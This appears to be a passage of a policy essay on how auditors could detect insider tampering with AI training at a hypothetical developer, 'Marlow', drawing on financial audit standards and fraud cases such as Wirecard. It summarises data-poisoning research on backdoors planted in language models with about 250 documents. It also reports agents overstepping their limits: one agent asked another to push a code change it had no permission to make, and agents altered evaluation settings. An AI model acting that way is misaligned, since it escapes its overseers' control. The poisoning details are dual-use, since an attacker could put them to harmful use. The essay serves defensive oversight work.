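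Human attention is therefore best saved for changes to things such as the reward signal, the list of permitted keys and the controls themselves. How much to save depends on what the company wants to prevent. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Anthropic's programmers describe looking for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or reverts, which are changes the team has to undo. That may be a sensible target for a coding product, but it would be a poor one for training controls, because a successful secret loyalty would cause neither an incident nor a revert until someone discovered it.

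#### What an agent can reach

Agents can also act on their own initiative. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated faults but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions and not rely on the instructions it gives the agent. OpenAI says that some of its agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026.

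At Marlow, the list of who can alter training must therefore include agents and record each one's permissions and the other agents it can contact. If one agent can read the reward code and ask a second agent to change it, the auditor should treat the pair as having both permissions.

The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the general IT controls around it work. That makes sense for software that applies a fixed rule, but an AI reviewer may respond differently to similar changes, follow instructions hidden in the code, and behave differently after an upgrade like the one in Clinton's example. Marlow should therefore treat every new version of the reviewer as a change to the control and test it again. Anthropic first lets new review agents make comments that a human has to approve, and its staff try to get malicious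 changes past them. Marlow's auditor could ask for a similar trial with harmless imitations of tampering. KPMG notes that management remains responsible for the controls whatever the agent does.

Anthropic's published approach is a useful starting point. The threats Clinton lists are compromised agents, poisoned outside software and ordinary security flaws. They don't include a trusted employee who deliberately uses an agent to corrupt a model, so a developer that copied the approach would need further controls for insider tampering.

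Agents make the walkthrough harder, because it depends on staff who can explain how their system works. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and nobody on the team has a complete mental model of it. If the same became true of Marlow's training code, an engineer might be unable to tell the auditor what would happen when someone skipped an approval. An agent could offer an explanation, but the auditor would have to treat it as inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. The auditor would also have to try skipping the approval in a test copy of the system.

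## Testing samples, and what samples miss

Suppose Marlow has fixed its approval rule by adding an outside reviewer for each dataset. The auditor must then check whether staff followed the rules all year, even though the auditor was absent for nearly all of the 600 datasets, 10,000 code changes and 40 large runs.

### Four kinds of test

GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide for auditors of US federal agencies, explains what inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance can each establish.

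In an inquiry, specific answers are better evidence than general ones, and several people's accounts are better than one person's. Observing the outside reviewer at work gives highly reliable evidence, but only about the day of the observation. Inspecting her records can cover the whole year, but a recorded approval doesn't show how carefully she read the data, so the auditor should generally also ask what she did before approving it. To re-perform her review, the auditor would read the same data and decide independently whether Marlow should have admitted it.

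Official guides disagree about the middle of this ranking. The White House budget office's guide to testing federal agencies' controls (OMB, 2005) ranks observation above inspection, whereas the PCAOB ranks inspection higher. The PCAOB's order makes more sense for insider tampering, because an insider is unlikely to plant a hidden behaviour while an auditor watches but may leave a trace in the records.

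Sampling generally doesn't suit controls that leave no record of each use. Separation of duties is the main example in PCAOB's *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling. GAO/CIGIE suggest that the auditor instead identify everyone who can reach an asset, directly or indirectly, and check whether somebody else reviews what they do. If nobody does, the auditor finds out whether the same people can also alter the records, which would let them commit a fraud and conceal it. At Marlow, the auditor would check every person and agent who can write to the weights, and look hardest at any who can also edit the logs.

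### Customary sample sizes

For a control that does leave a record, the number of items to test depends mainly on how often the control runs.

| How often the control runs | Items to test, GAO/CIGIE | Items to test, OMB |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Possibly every instance | 1 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 2 |
| Monthly | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| Twice a month | 3 to 8 | No figure |
| Weekly | 5 to 9 | 10 |
| Daily | A statistical sample, usually 45 or somewhat fewer | 30 |
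| Many times a day | A statistical sample, usually 45 | 45 |

Private audit firms use similar sample sizes. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms. The firms' usual settings produce samples of 22 to 59 items, and their auditors typically plan on finding no deviations.

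Marlow's weekly comparison of merged changes with approvals runs 52 times a year, so the auditor would check five to nine of those weeks. If staff skipped the comparison in just one week, a sample of nine would include that week about 17% of the time.

Auditors sample automated controls less often than manual ones. The repository's block on merging unapproved code should work the same way every time, so the auditor can test it a few times and then concentrate on who could have switched it off. OMB let agencies test a fully automated control as rarely as once every three years if nobody had changed it and controls over changes were adequate. That interval would be far too long for a company that changes its training code 40 times a day.

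### The arithmetic behind the numbers

Suppose that staff skip a control in a fraction p of all cases. A randomly chosen item then has a 1 − p chance of showing no deviation, and a sample of n items has a (1 − p)^n chance of showing none at all. The auditor decides on a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations that would still be acceptable, and on a level of confidence. For 95% confidence, a control that fails at the tolerable rate should have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean sample. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

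n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds the answer up.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Calculation | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4 | 59 |
| 90% | 5% | −2.303 / −0.0513 = 44.9 | 45 |
| 90% | 10% | −2.303 / −0.1054 = 21.9 | 22 |

Published figures vary slightly. GAO/CIGIE use 58 for the first row, which gives 94.9% confidence, while the PCAOB uses 60 in its example.

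The formula doesn't include the size of the population, which has almost no effect unless the population is very small. If a sample of 59 changes contains no deviations, the deviation rate is probably below 5%, whether the population is 10,000 changes or ten million.

An auditor who tests 45 items and finds one deviation can be 90% confident only that the true deviation rate, p, is below about 8.4%. At that rate, the chance of finding no more than one deviation, (1 − p)^45 + 45p(1 − p)^44, is about 10%. Because 8.4% is above the tolerable rate of 5% but below 10%, GAO/CIGIE allow an auditor of financial reporting who had planned to rely heavily on the control to rely on it somewhat less. An auditor who finds two deviations should conclude that the control isn't working.

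If an auditor finds one deviation and tests more items in the hope of a better result, a control that fails too often is more likely to pass. For example, a control that fails 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing a test that requires 45 clean items. That chance rises to about 12% if the auditor draws 45 more items whenever the first sample contains exactly one deviation, and passes the control if the second sample is clean. GAO/CIGIE therefore tell auditors not to judge an enlarged sample by the standard tables. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let their auditors double the sample, but another usually doesn't because it expects to find more deviations.

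If the company can't find the record of an approval, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count that item as a deviation and consider why the record is missing. Otherwise, anyone who had skipped an approval could improve the test result by discarding the paperwork.

### One bad change among 10,000

Suppose a Marlow administrator switches off the approval rule for a minute, merges one malicious change and switches the rule back on. A random sample of 25, the minimum one firm in the survey uses for testing revenue, has a 0.25% chance of including that change. The table shows the chance that a sample includes at least one bad change, depending on how many of the 10,000 are bad.

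| Items sampled | 1 bad change | 20 bad changes | 200 bad changes | 500 bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 45 | 0.45% | 9% | 60% | 90% |
| 59 | 0.59% | 11% | 70% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The method works well for the last column, where 5% of changes are bad, because auditors chose the sample sizes to detect rates of about 5%. If hurried reviewers often skip approvals, the sample will probably show it and Marlow can correct the habit. An insider may need only one bad change. To have a 95% chance of including that change in the sample, the auditor would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 changes.

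These percentages are the best case, because an auditor may sample a bad change without recognising it as bad. The administrator's change lacks an approval, but if a colleague had approved it without understanding it, an auditor who checked only approvals would record no deviation.

Financial auditors also reason that errors should be rarer than control deviations, which is fair for accidents but not for an insider acting deliberately. The PCAOB notes that a payment missing its approval may still have been proper. The accounts go wrong only when a control failure and an error affect the same transaction. An insider arranges for the two to coincide, by waiting for a lapse or causing one, and a 1% deviation rate at Marlow would offer 100 opportunities a year.

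Sampling still makes tampering harder. If staff almost never skip approvals, the administrator's unapproved change looks odd to anyone who comes across it, whereas it would attract no attention among hundreds of skipped approvals a year. But the PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. If the harm is too great to accept any uncertainty, it says, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data."

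### How little poisoned data may be enough

Financial fraud often has to be large to be worth committing. WorldCom's false entries came to $3.8 billion, so an auditor who examined the largest entries had a reasonable chance of finding some. Research on data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data, suggests that even a small amount of tampering may work.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more data, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double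 that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. A hundred documents didn't reliably work, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

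Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Previous studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly's team saw the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

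Producing gibberish is much simpler than following a secret loyalty, which would have to guide a model's behaviour in many situations while staying hidden. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more training on clean data could weaken the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could give a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

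Later experiments have filled part of this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then turned the models into agents using clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 93% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the larger model's rate was about 10%.

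That 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents. But the largest model still ran the command in some tests when trained on only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

Larger models aren't always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one entity over another without a trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A secret loyalty could resemble either this general preference or a triggered backdoor. All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody has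 shown publicly how many documents it would take to give a frontier model a secret loyalty.

An auditor can't safely assume that the number of poisoned documents is large. Suppose Marlow trains on a billion documents, and 250 of them are poisoned. By the same formula, the auditor would have to read about 12 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding even one.

Small datasets are easier to check because one person can read them in full. If 30 of the 8,000 legal conversations were bad, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have about a 7% chance of seeing any of the bad ones, but one person could read all 8,000 in a few weeks.

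### Changes missing from the list

All these calculations assume that the bad item is in the population. The administrator's change was in it because the change went through the repository. If the administrator had edited a file directly on the training cluster, the repository would have no record of the edit, and even testing all 10,000 merged changes would miss it.

Accountants call this the completeness problem, and the list of user accounts had it too. The PCAOB tells auditors to draw the sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded debts, for example, an auditor checks payments made after year-end to see whether the company already owed the money at year-end. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor starts with shipping documents. The audit firm Linford & Co notes that in SOC 2 work, too, how a company generated its list can affect how the auditor should sample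 from it.

Marlow's auditor needs equivalents of the shipping documents.

| Convenient list | What could be missing | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approved datasets | A file that a run read without approval | Storage records of every file each run opened |
| Changes merged in the repository | Code edited directly on the cluster | Fingerprints of the code each run executed |
| Runs started by the launch service | A run that an administrator started another way | The cluster's record of every job |
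| Reports of mid-run repairs | A command that nobody reported | The cluster's command log, and unexplained jumps between checkpoints |

Before drawing any sample, the auditor should compare the convenient list and the alternative source in full. A program can do this quickly, and one unmatched file deserves more attention than dozens of properly approved ones. But the alternative source may also have gaps. For example, storage records might omit a file that an engineer had already copied onto the training machine. If the people with the most access can also falsify these records, the comparison may show nothing wrong.

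### Checking every item by machine

Marlow's approvals are digital, so the auditor doesn't have to sample them. A program can check, for each of the 10,000 changes, whether someone other than the author approved it, whether that person had the authority to do so, and whether the approval came before the merge. This check would find the administrator's unapproved change, which a sample of 59 has only a 0.59% chance of including. Marlow could also run the check after every merge, and so find problems early enough to stop a release.

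GAO/CIGIE point out that if an exception report is incomplete, the control fails even when staff follow up every exception in it. The auditor therefore has to test the rules in Marlow's program and find out who can change them. It would be better for the auditor to run a separate program on the raw records.

Testing every item removes sampling risk, the risk that a sample differs from the whole. It doesn't remove what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, which includes choosing the wrong test or failing to recognise a problem in a document. A program that checks only whether approvals exist would pass the 71 merges that an AI agent approved under Adam Manji's name. It would also pass a malicious change that deceived an honest reviewer.

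The next step would be to have an AI model read the content of every change and dataset. Its usefulness would depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model catches 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 changes, it would raise about 100 false alarms, or two a week, which Marlow's staff could investigate. Among a billion documents, even a 0.1% rate would produce a million false alarms.

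Some poisoned data may also look harmless to any reader. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose in the style of technical documents, with no telltale format to filter out. Souly and colleagues cite other researchers who taught a model a response to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that data poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

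### Reading the riskiest items in full

People can read some items more carefully than others. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and to sample the rest. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage their auditors to test every item larger than the tolerable error for the account.

Training changes have no dollar value to sort by, so Marlow's auditor would select them by what they can affect. If 300 of the 10,000 changes affected the reward signal, the list of permitted keys or the controls themselves, and a specialist needed two hours for each, one person could read them all in about 15 weeks. That is expensive but feasible for a company that can afford 40 large training runs. The auditor should also examine all 40 runs and every mid-run intervention that went beyond a simple restart.

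A specialist would review any malicious change among those 300. If the change were among the other 9,700, a sample of 59 would include it only about 0.6% of the time. An insider who knew the categories would therefore try to make the change outside them, perhaps in a shared library that the reward code uses. The auditor can make this harder by keeping some categories secret and changing them each year. The specialist may also read the malicious change and see nothing wrong with it.

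### Unannounced selection

Companies usually know roughly when the auditor will come and which period the tests will cover. For efficiency, GAO/CIGIE let auditors do most of their control testing on the first nine or ten months of the year and only limited testing on the rest. This is sensible if mistakes occur at a steady rate, but an insider who knew the schedule could delay misconduct until the final months, when it is less likely to be tested.

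Marlow's auditor could instead arrive on random dates, copy the relevant records before naming the sample, and test items from the whole period. Staff would have no chance to add missing approvals or to be unusually careful for a week. If a large training run was under way, the auditor could immediately compare the data the run was reading with the approved list.

The sample should be random as well. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let auditors select items for control tests haphazardly, meaning without a system, and only one of the five requires a larger sample to compensate. There is some evidence that people who choose this way struggle to avoid bias. For example, an insider who had seen several audits might learn that the auditor rarely picks very short changes. Choosing the sample with random numbers that Marlow cannot see in advance would remove that advantage.

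However, a sample of 59 has the same 0.59% chance of including one particular change whether or not Marlow expects the sample, and a determined insider might accept that risk. Surprise sampling is more useful against tampering that takes many steps or lasts for weeks, since each step is another chance to discover it.

### Reconciling logs with computing use

Training a model uses chips, which leaves evidence outside the approval system, including job records, electricity use and, if the developer rents the chips, a bill. An auditor can add up the computing time in Marlow's launch records and experiment log and compare the total with the chips' actual use, and a large secret run would appear as a gap between the two.

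The comparison is stronger evidence when different people control the two sources. GAO/CIGIE give the example of an agency that checks its cash balances against the Treasury's system, which the agency doesn't run. Comparing two internal systems that aren't sufficiently independent is weaker evidence, because the auditor must also establish that the systems are reliable. At Marlow, the same administrators may run both the launch service and the cluster's job records, so a cloud provider's bill would be better evidence.

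But a bill is usually too coarse to reveal a small training run. Suppose the provider charges Marlow for 10 million chip-hours and the logs account for 9.7 million. Crashed jobs and idle machines could explain the gap of 300,000, so an auditor could not detect an unauthorised round of fine-tuning that took 500 chip-hours, or 0.005% of the total.

Matching individual jobs with approved launches and registered experiments would be more precise, since any unmatched job, however small, needs an explanation. But the auditor would again depend on internal records. An insider could also register the fine-tuning as one of Marlow's many permitted experiments, then try to get the resulting weights into a release. To catch this, the auditor would have to use the released weights' fingerprints to trace them to the runs that produced them.

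Even a perfect match between jobs and launches would not reveal a poisoned dataset in an approved run, because the chips do about the same amount of work whatever the data contains.

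## When the evidence comes from the people being audited

Marlow supplied almost everything its auditor has used so far. Its staff wrote the system description and the list of controls, answered the auditor's questions, and run the computers that produce the logs. The auditor has little choice but to rely on this evidence, because only the company knows how its systems work. Relying on it is fairly safe when the company is honest but a bit careless, as most are. The risk is much greater if the person who tampered with training also prepared the evidence.

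| What Marlow supplies | How it could mislead | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| System description | It omits a cluster on which staff also train models | Compare it with hardware purchases and cloud bills |
| List of controls | It omits an emergency account that bypasses them | Get the list of accounts with write access from the system itself |
| Logs | An administrator has edited or deleted entries | Compare them with records that someone else holds |
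| Explanations | Staff repeat what a manager told them to say | Question several people separately and ask for documents |
| Internal audit's work | The internal auditors avoided the chief executive's projects | Repeat some of their tests and look for gaps in their plan |
| Letter of representation | The people who signed it lied | Rely on other tests for anything important |

In a letter of representation, management confirms in writing what it has told the auditor. In a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, for example, management states that it has disclosed every control deficiency it knows of and any fraud involving senior managers. Under PCAOB standards, the letter supplements the auditor's testing but can't replace it. The letter is useful mainly because an executive who hid something can't later claim that the auditor never asked.

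AI evaluators have begun to collect similar statements. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

### What auditing standards require in return

Auditors must exercise professional scepticism, which the PCAOB defines as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. They may believe that a client's managers are honest, but they must not accept weaker evidence for that reason. Scepticism is hard to maintain towards people the auditor has known for years, most of whom are honest. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts at spotting forgeries.

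In a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally considered more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is considered more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. If the company produced the information, the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls meant to ensure them.

Honest companies can also produce incomplete evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts selected by an AI-driven search, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and that the missing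 transcripts contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also contained an inaccurate summary of a survey about how the company's models were used internally. METR (2026) found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Neither mistake looks like deception, but an auditor who accepted the company's own list or summary would have repeated it.

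Because executives can bypass most controls, the PCAOB also requires some fraud tests in every audit, even when management seems trustworthy. The auditor examines journal entries, checks accounting estimates for bias, and asks what business purpose any significant unusual transaction served. At Marlow, the auditor could similarly check discretionary decisions, such as the choice of checkpoint, for bias and investigate datasets whose purpose the team can't explain.

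### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. It claimed that partner companies handled payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held much of the resulting money in escrow accounts. By 2020 these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's assets.

Ernst & Young's German firm approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade. For several of those years, cash that Wirecard reported was supposed to be at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years the auditors had not asked OCBC directly about the balances, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

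In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate after the newspaper published evidence that much of the partner business was fictitious. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify the revenue from that business for 2016 to 2018, or confirm that about €1 billion in escrow existed. By then Wirecard had a new trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines.

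In June 2020 both banks told Ernst & Young that the documents about the accounts were spurious and that Wirecard was not a customer. Junior bank employees had apparently signed some of them. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

Martin Wambach, an accountant who investigated Ernst & Young's audits of Wirecard for a German parliamentary inquiry, concluded in 2021 that the auditors had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' oral assurances on important questions. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that Ernst & Young had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public-interest" clients.

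Ernst & Young argued that even a very thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. That defence is reasonable when bank employees sign false documents, but weak for the years in Singapore, when a letter to the bank might have exposed the fraud. Under the PCAOB's current standard, which took effect in 2025, an auditor who wants evidence of cash held by an outside party must ask that party or look directly at its records.

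If Marlow's auditor accepts a log file exported by an administrator, the evidence is about as reliable as Wirecard's screenshots. Marlow also has no outside party that could confirm the log, as the bank could have confirmed Wirecard's balances. A cloud provider may know how much computing a run used, and a contractor may have copies of the data it delivered, but normally nobody outside Marlow has a record of which data the run used.

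### Override and collusion

An executive could override Marlow's controls without touching a computer, by telling an engineer that a dataset is urgent and confidential, moving an awkward reviewer to another project, or approving an exception "just this once". Each instruction may look normal to the person who receives it.

Collusion is a different problem because the people involved know what they are doing. Separation of duties works only if at least one of them refuses. Suppose one reviewer in 20 would go along with a corrupt request. If two reviewers decide independently, both will go along in one case in 400. Both are much more likely to go along when the same executive sets their pay or picks them because they are friends.

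At HealthSouth, an American hospital company, finance staff inflated the accounts for years until 2003. They knew the auditors didn't usually examine additions to fixed assets below $5,000, so they split the false entries into thousands of smaller amounts. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. The approvals and supporting documents looked convincing because the people who normally produced them were part of the fraud.

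At an AI developer, the main difficulty is that the suspected tamperer may be an executive who signs the assertion or an administrator who runs the logs. The administrator is the easier case, because honest managers want to catch a rogue employee as much as the auditor does and can give the logs to a separate team. But if the chief executive is tampering, the people who write the system description and answer the auditor's questions all work for the tamperer.

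### Safeguards against a dishonest executive

Sarbanes-Oxley tries to deter executives with personal liability, both by punishing false certifications and by banning officers and directors from misleading the auditor. But prosecutors still have to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's chief executive, was the first to stand trial under the Act, and a jury acquitted him of the accounting fraud in 2005 even though the company's finance chiefs testified against him. Liability may also do little to deter someone who hopes to use a secretly loyal model to seize power, since they could control the prosecutors if they succeeded. It should work better on subordinates, who would also risk prison but might get little of the reward.

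A board's audit committee can order an investigation that the chief executive would prefer to avoid. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, whose report did much to expose the fraud. But Wirecard had no audit committee until 2019, years after the fraud began. An AI developer's audit committee would also need at least one member who understands training well enough to notice an evasive answer.

Whistleblowers have a better record of finding fraud than auditors do. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 workplace frauds in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, and external audits exposed 3%. Most of these were ordinary thefts and frauds, so the figures may not carry over to AI training, but they are a good reason for auditors to talk to junior staff in private. Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and the SEC can pay informants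 10% to 30% of large penalties.

Somebody also has to act on the tip. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, began an internal investigation in 2018, but the company's leaders sidelined it. Documents from Gill then reached the Financial Times. The German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning short selling of Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

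AI could weaken this safeguard. HealthSouth's executives needed many accountants to make false entries, and any of them could have exposed the fraud. A chief executive who used AI systems instead might need no human accomplices, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

Internal auditors are employees, but they are there all year and hear things that outside auditors would miss. How well they guard against managers overriding controls depends on whom they report to. At WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, reported partly to Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who was directing the fraud. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit that was about to expose it. She went ahead and took the findings to the board's audit committee, to which she also reported.

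Marlow's board should therefore be the only body that can appoint, pay or dismiss the head of internal audit. The external auditor can then use the internal team's work but must repeat some of it, and the PCAOB expects auditors to rely less on such work where the risk is higher. The external auditor should itself test what the chief executive can do. The internal team would be more useful doing routine work, such as matching jobs with approved launches each day. A company with too few people with the right skills could hire an outside firm to do part of that work.

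### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic shows these problems in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had in July was low. The supporting claim that comes closest to addressing insider tampering is that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes less than a page to this claim, compared with about nine pages on whether the models have strong hidden capabilities.

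Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In audit terms, they read management's assertion and its supporting explanation but tested no controls.

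The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the report's internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

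Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a reader of a future review under the same terms could not know how many others were never published.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promises a METR team "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

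The first results appeared on 5 November and concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. With much more evidence, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

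But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered less in METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

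In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

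The trade-off would be worse for an opinion on training controls, because most of the evidence would be computing and training information, which Anthropic gives as examples of what it can't publish. In finance, PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's working papers even though outsiders can't, but no equivalent inspector can yet read what METR saw.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true because the arrangement is voluntary, and it limits what METR could do in a serious dispute. But METR has already published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred not to see, and the company would do some damage to its reputation if it ended METR's access soon after an awkward finding.

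### How much to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could see how much an auditor relied on the developer. The cost figures are their own very uncertain estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests on one system, some documents and interviews, written statements about training | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
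| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of training logs and data, computing records and interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with full access to models, training data and staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
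| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

METR's October review used less evidence than AAL-1 calls for because it included no model tests. The embedded team's access looks closer to AAL-2, although it had been in place for only about three weeks when the first results came out.

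Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 audit could be quite useful against a rogue engineer, who is deceiving the company as well as the auditor, so the company has a strong reason to help the auditor. It would be much weaker against a chief executive, because the auditor assumes the company isn't lying.

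Even an AAL-3 audit could miss a small act of tampering. In the paper's example of an AAL-3 conclusion, the auditor rules out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but a short round of fine-tuning could fall below that size. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect relatively small hidden runs only at AAL-4.

They also suggest that when a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it should assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. That would at least stop a company from improving its result by withholding records.

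### Evidence that management cannot easily rewrite

A financial auditor can confirm a company's cash balance by writing to its bank. An AI developer has no comparable outside party for its auditor to ask, but it can create records that its own staff would struggle to change afterwards.

#### Committing records to an outsider

Marlow could send a fingerprint of its latest log entries to an outside custodian every minute. The custodian can't reconstruct the entries from the fingerprint, so Marlow reveals no secrets. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it. If an administrator alters or deletes an old entry, Marlow's log no longer matches the custodian's fingerprints, and the auditor can see roughly where the mismatch begins.

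Marlow can commit to decisions in the same way. For example, it could send the fingerprint of its checkpoint selection rule before a run starts. If someone later rewrote the rule to favour a particular checkpoint, the new version would not match the fingerprint.

Fingerprints take little computing and almost no storage. However, an administrator could falsify an entry before the next fingerprint goes out, or stop the logging service while tampering. The custodian should therefore report any interruption to the auditor at once. Fingerprints also can't show whether an entry was true when Marlow first recorded it.

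#### Direct read access

An auditor who can search the original records doesn't have to trust an export. At WorldCom, Sullivan tightly controlled access to the full set of journal entries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2002 that one of Cooper's internal auditors, Gene Morse, got access with help from a colleague in the computing department who was testing new software. Morse then found the false entries himself.

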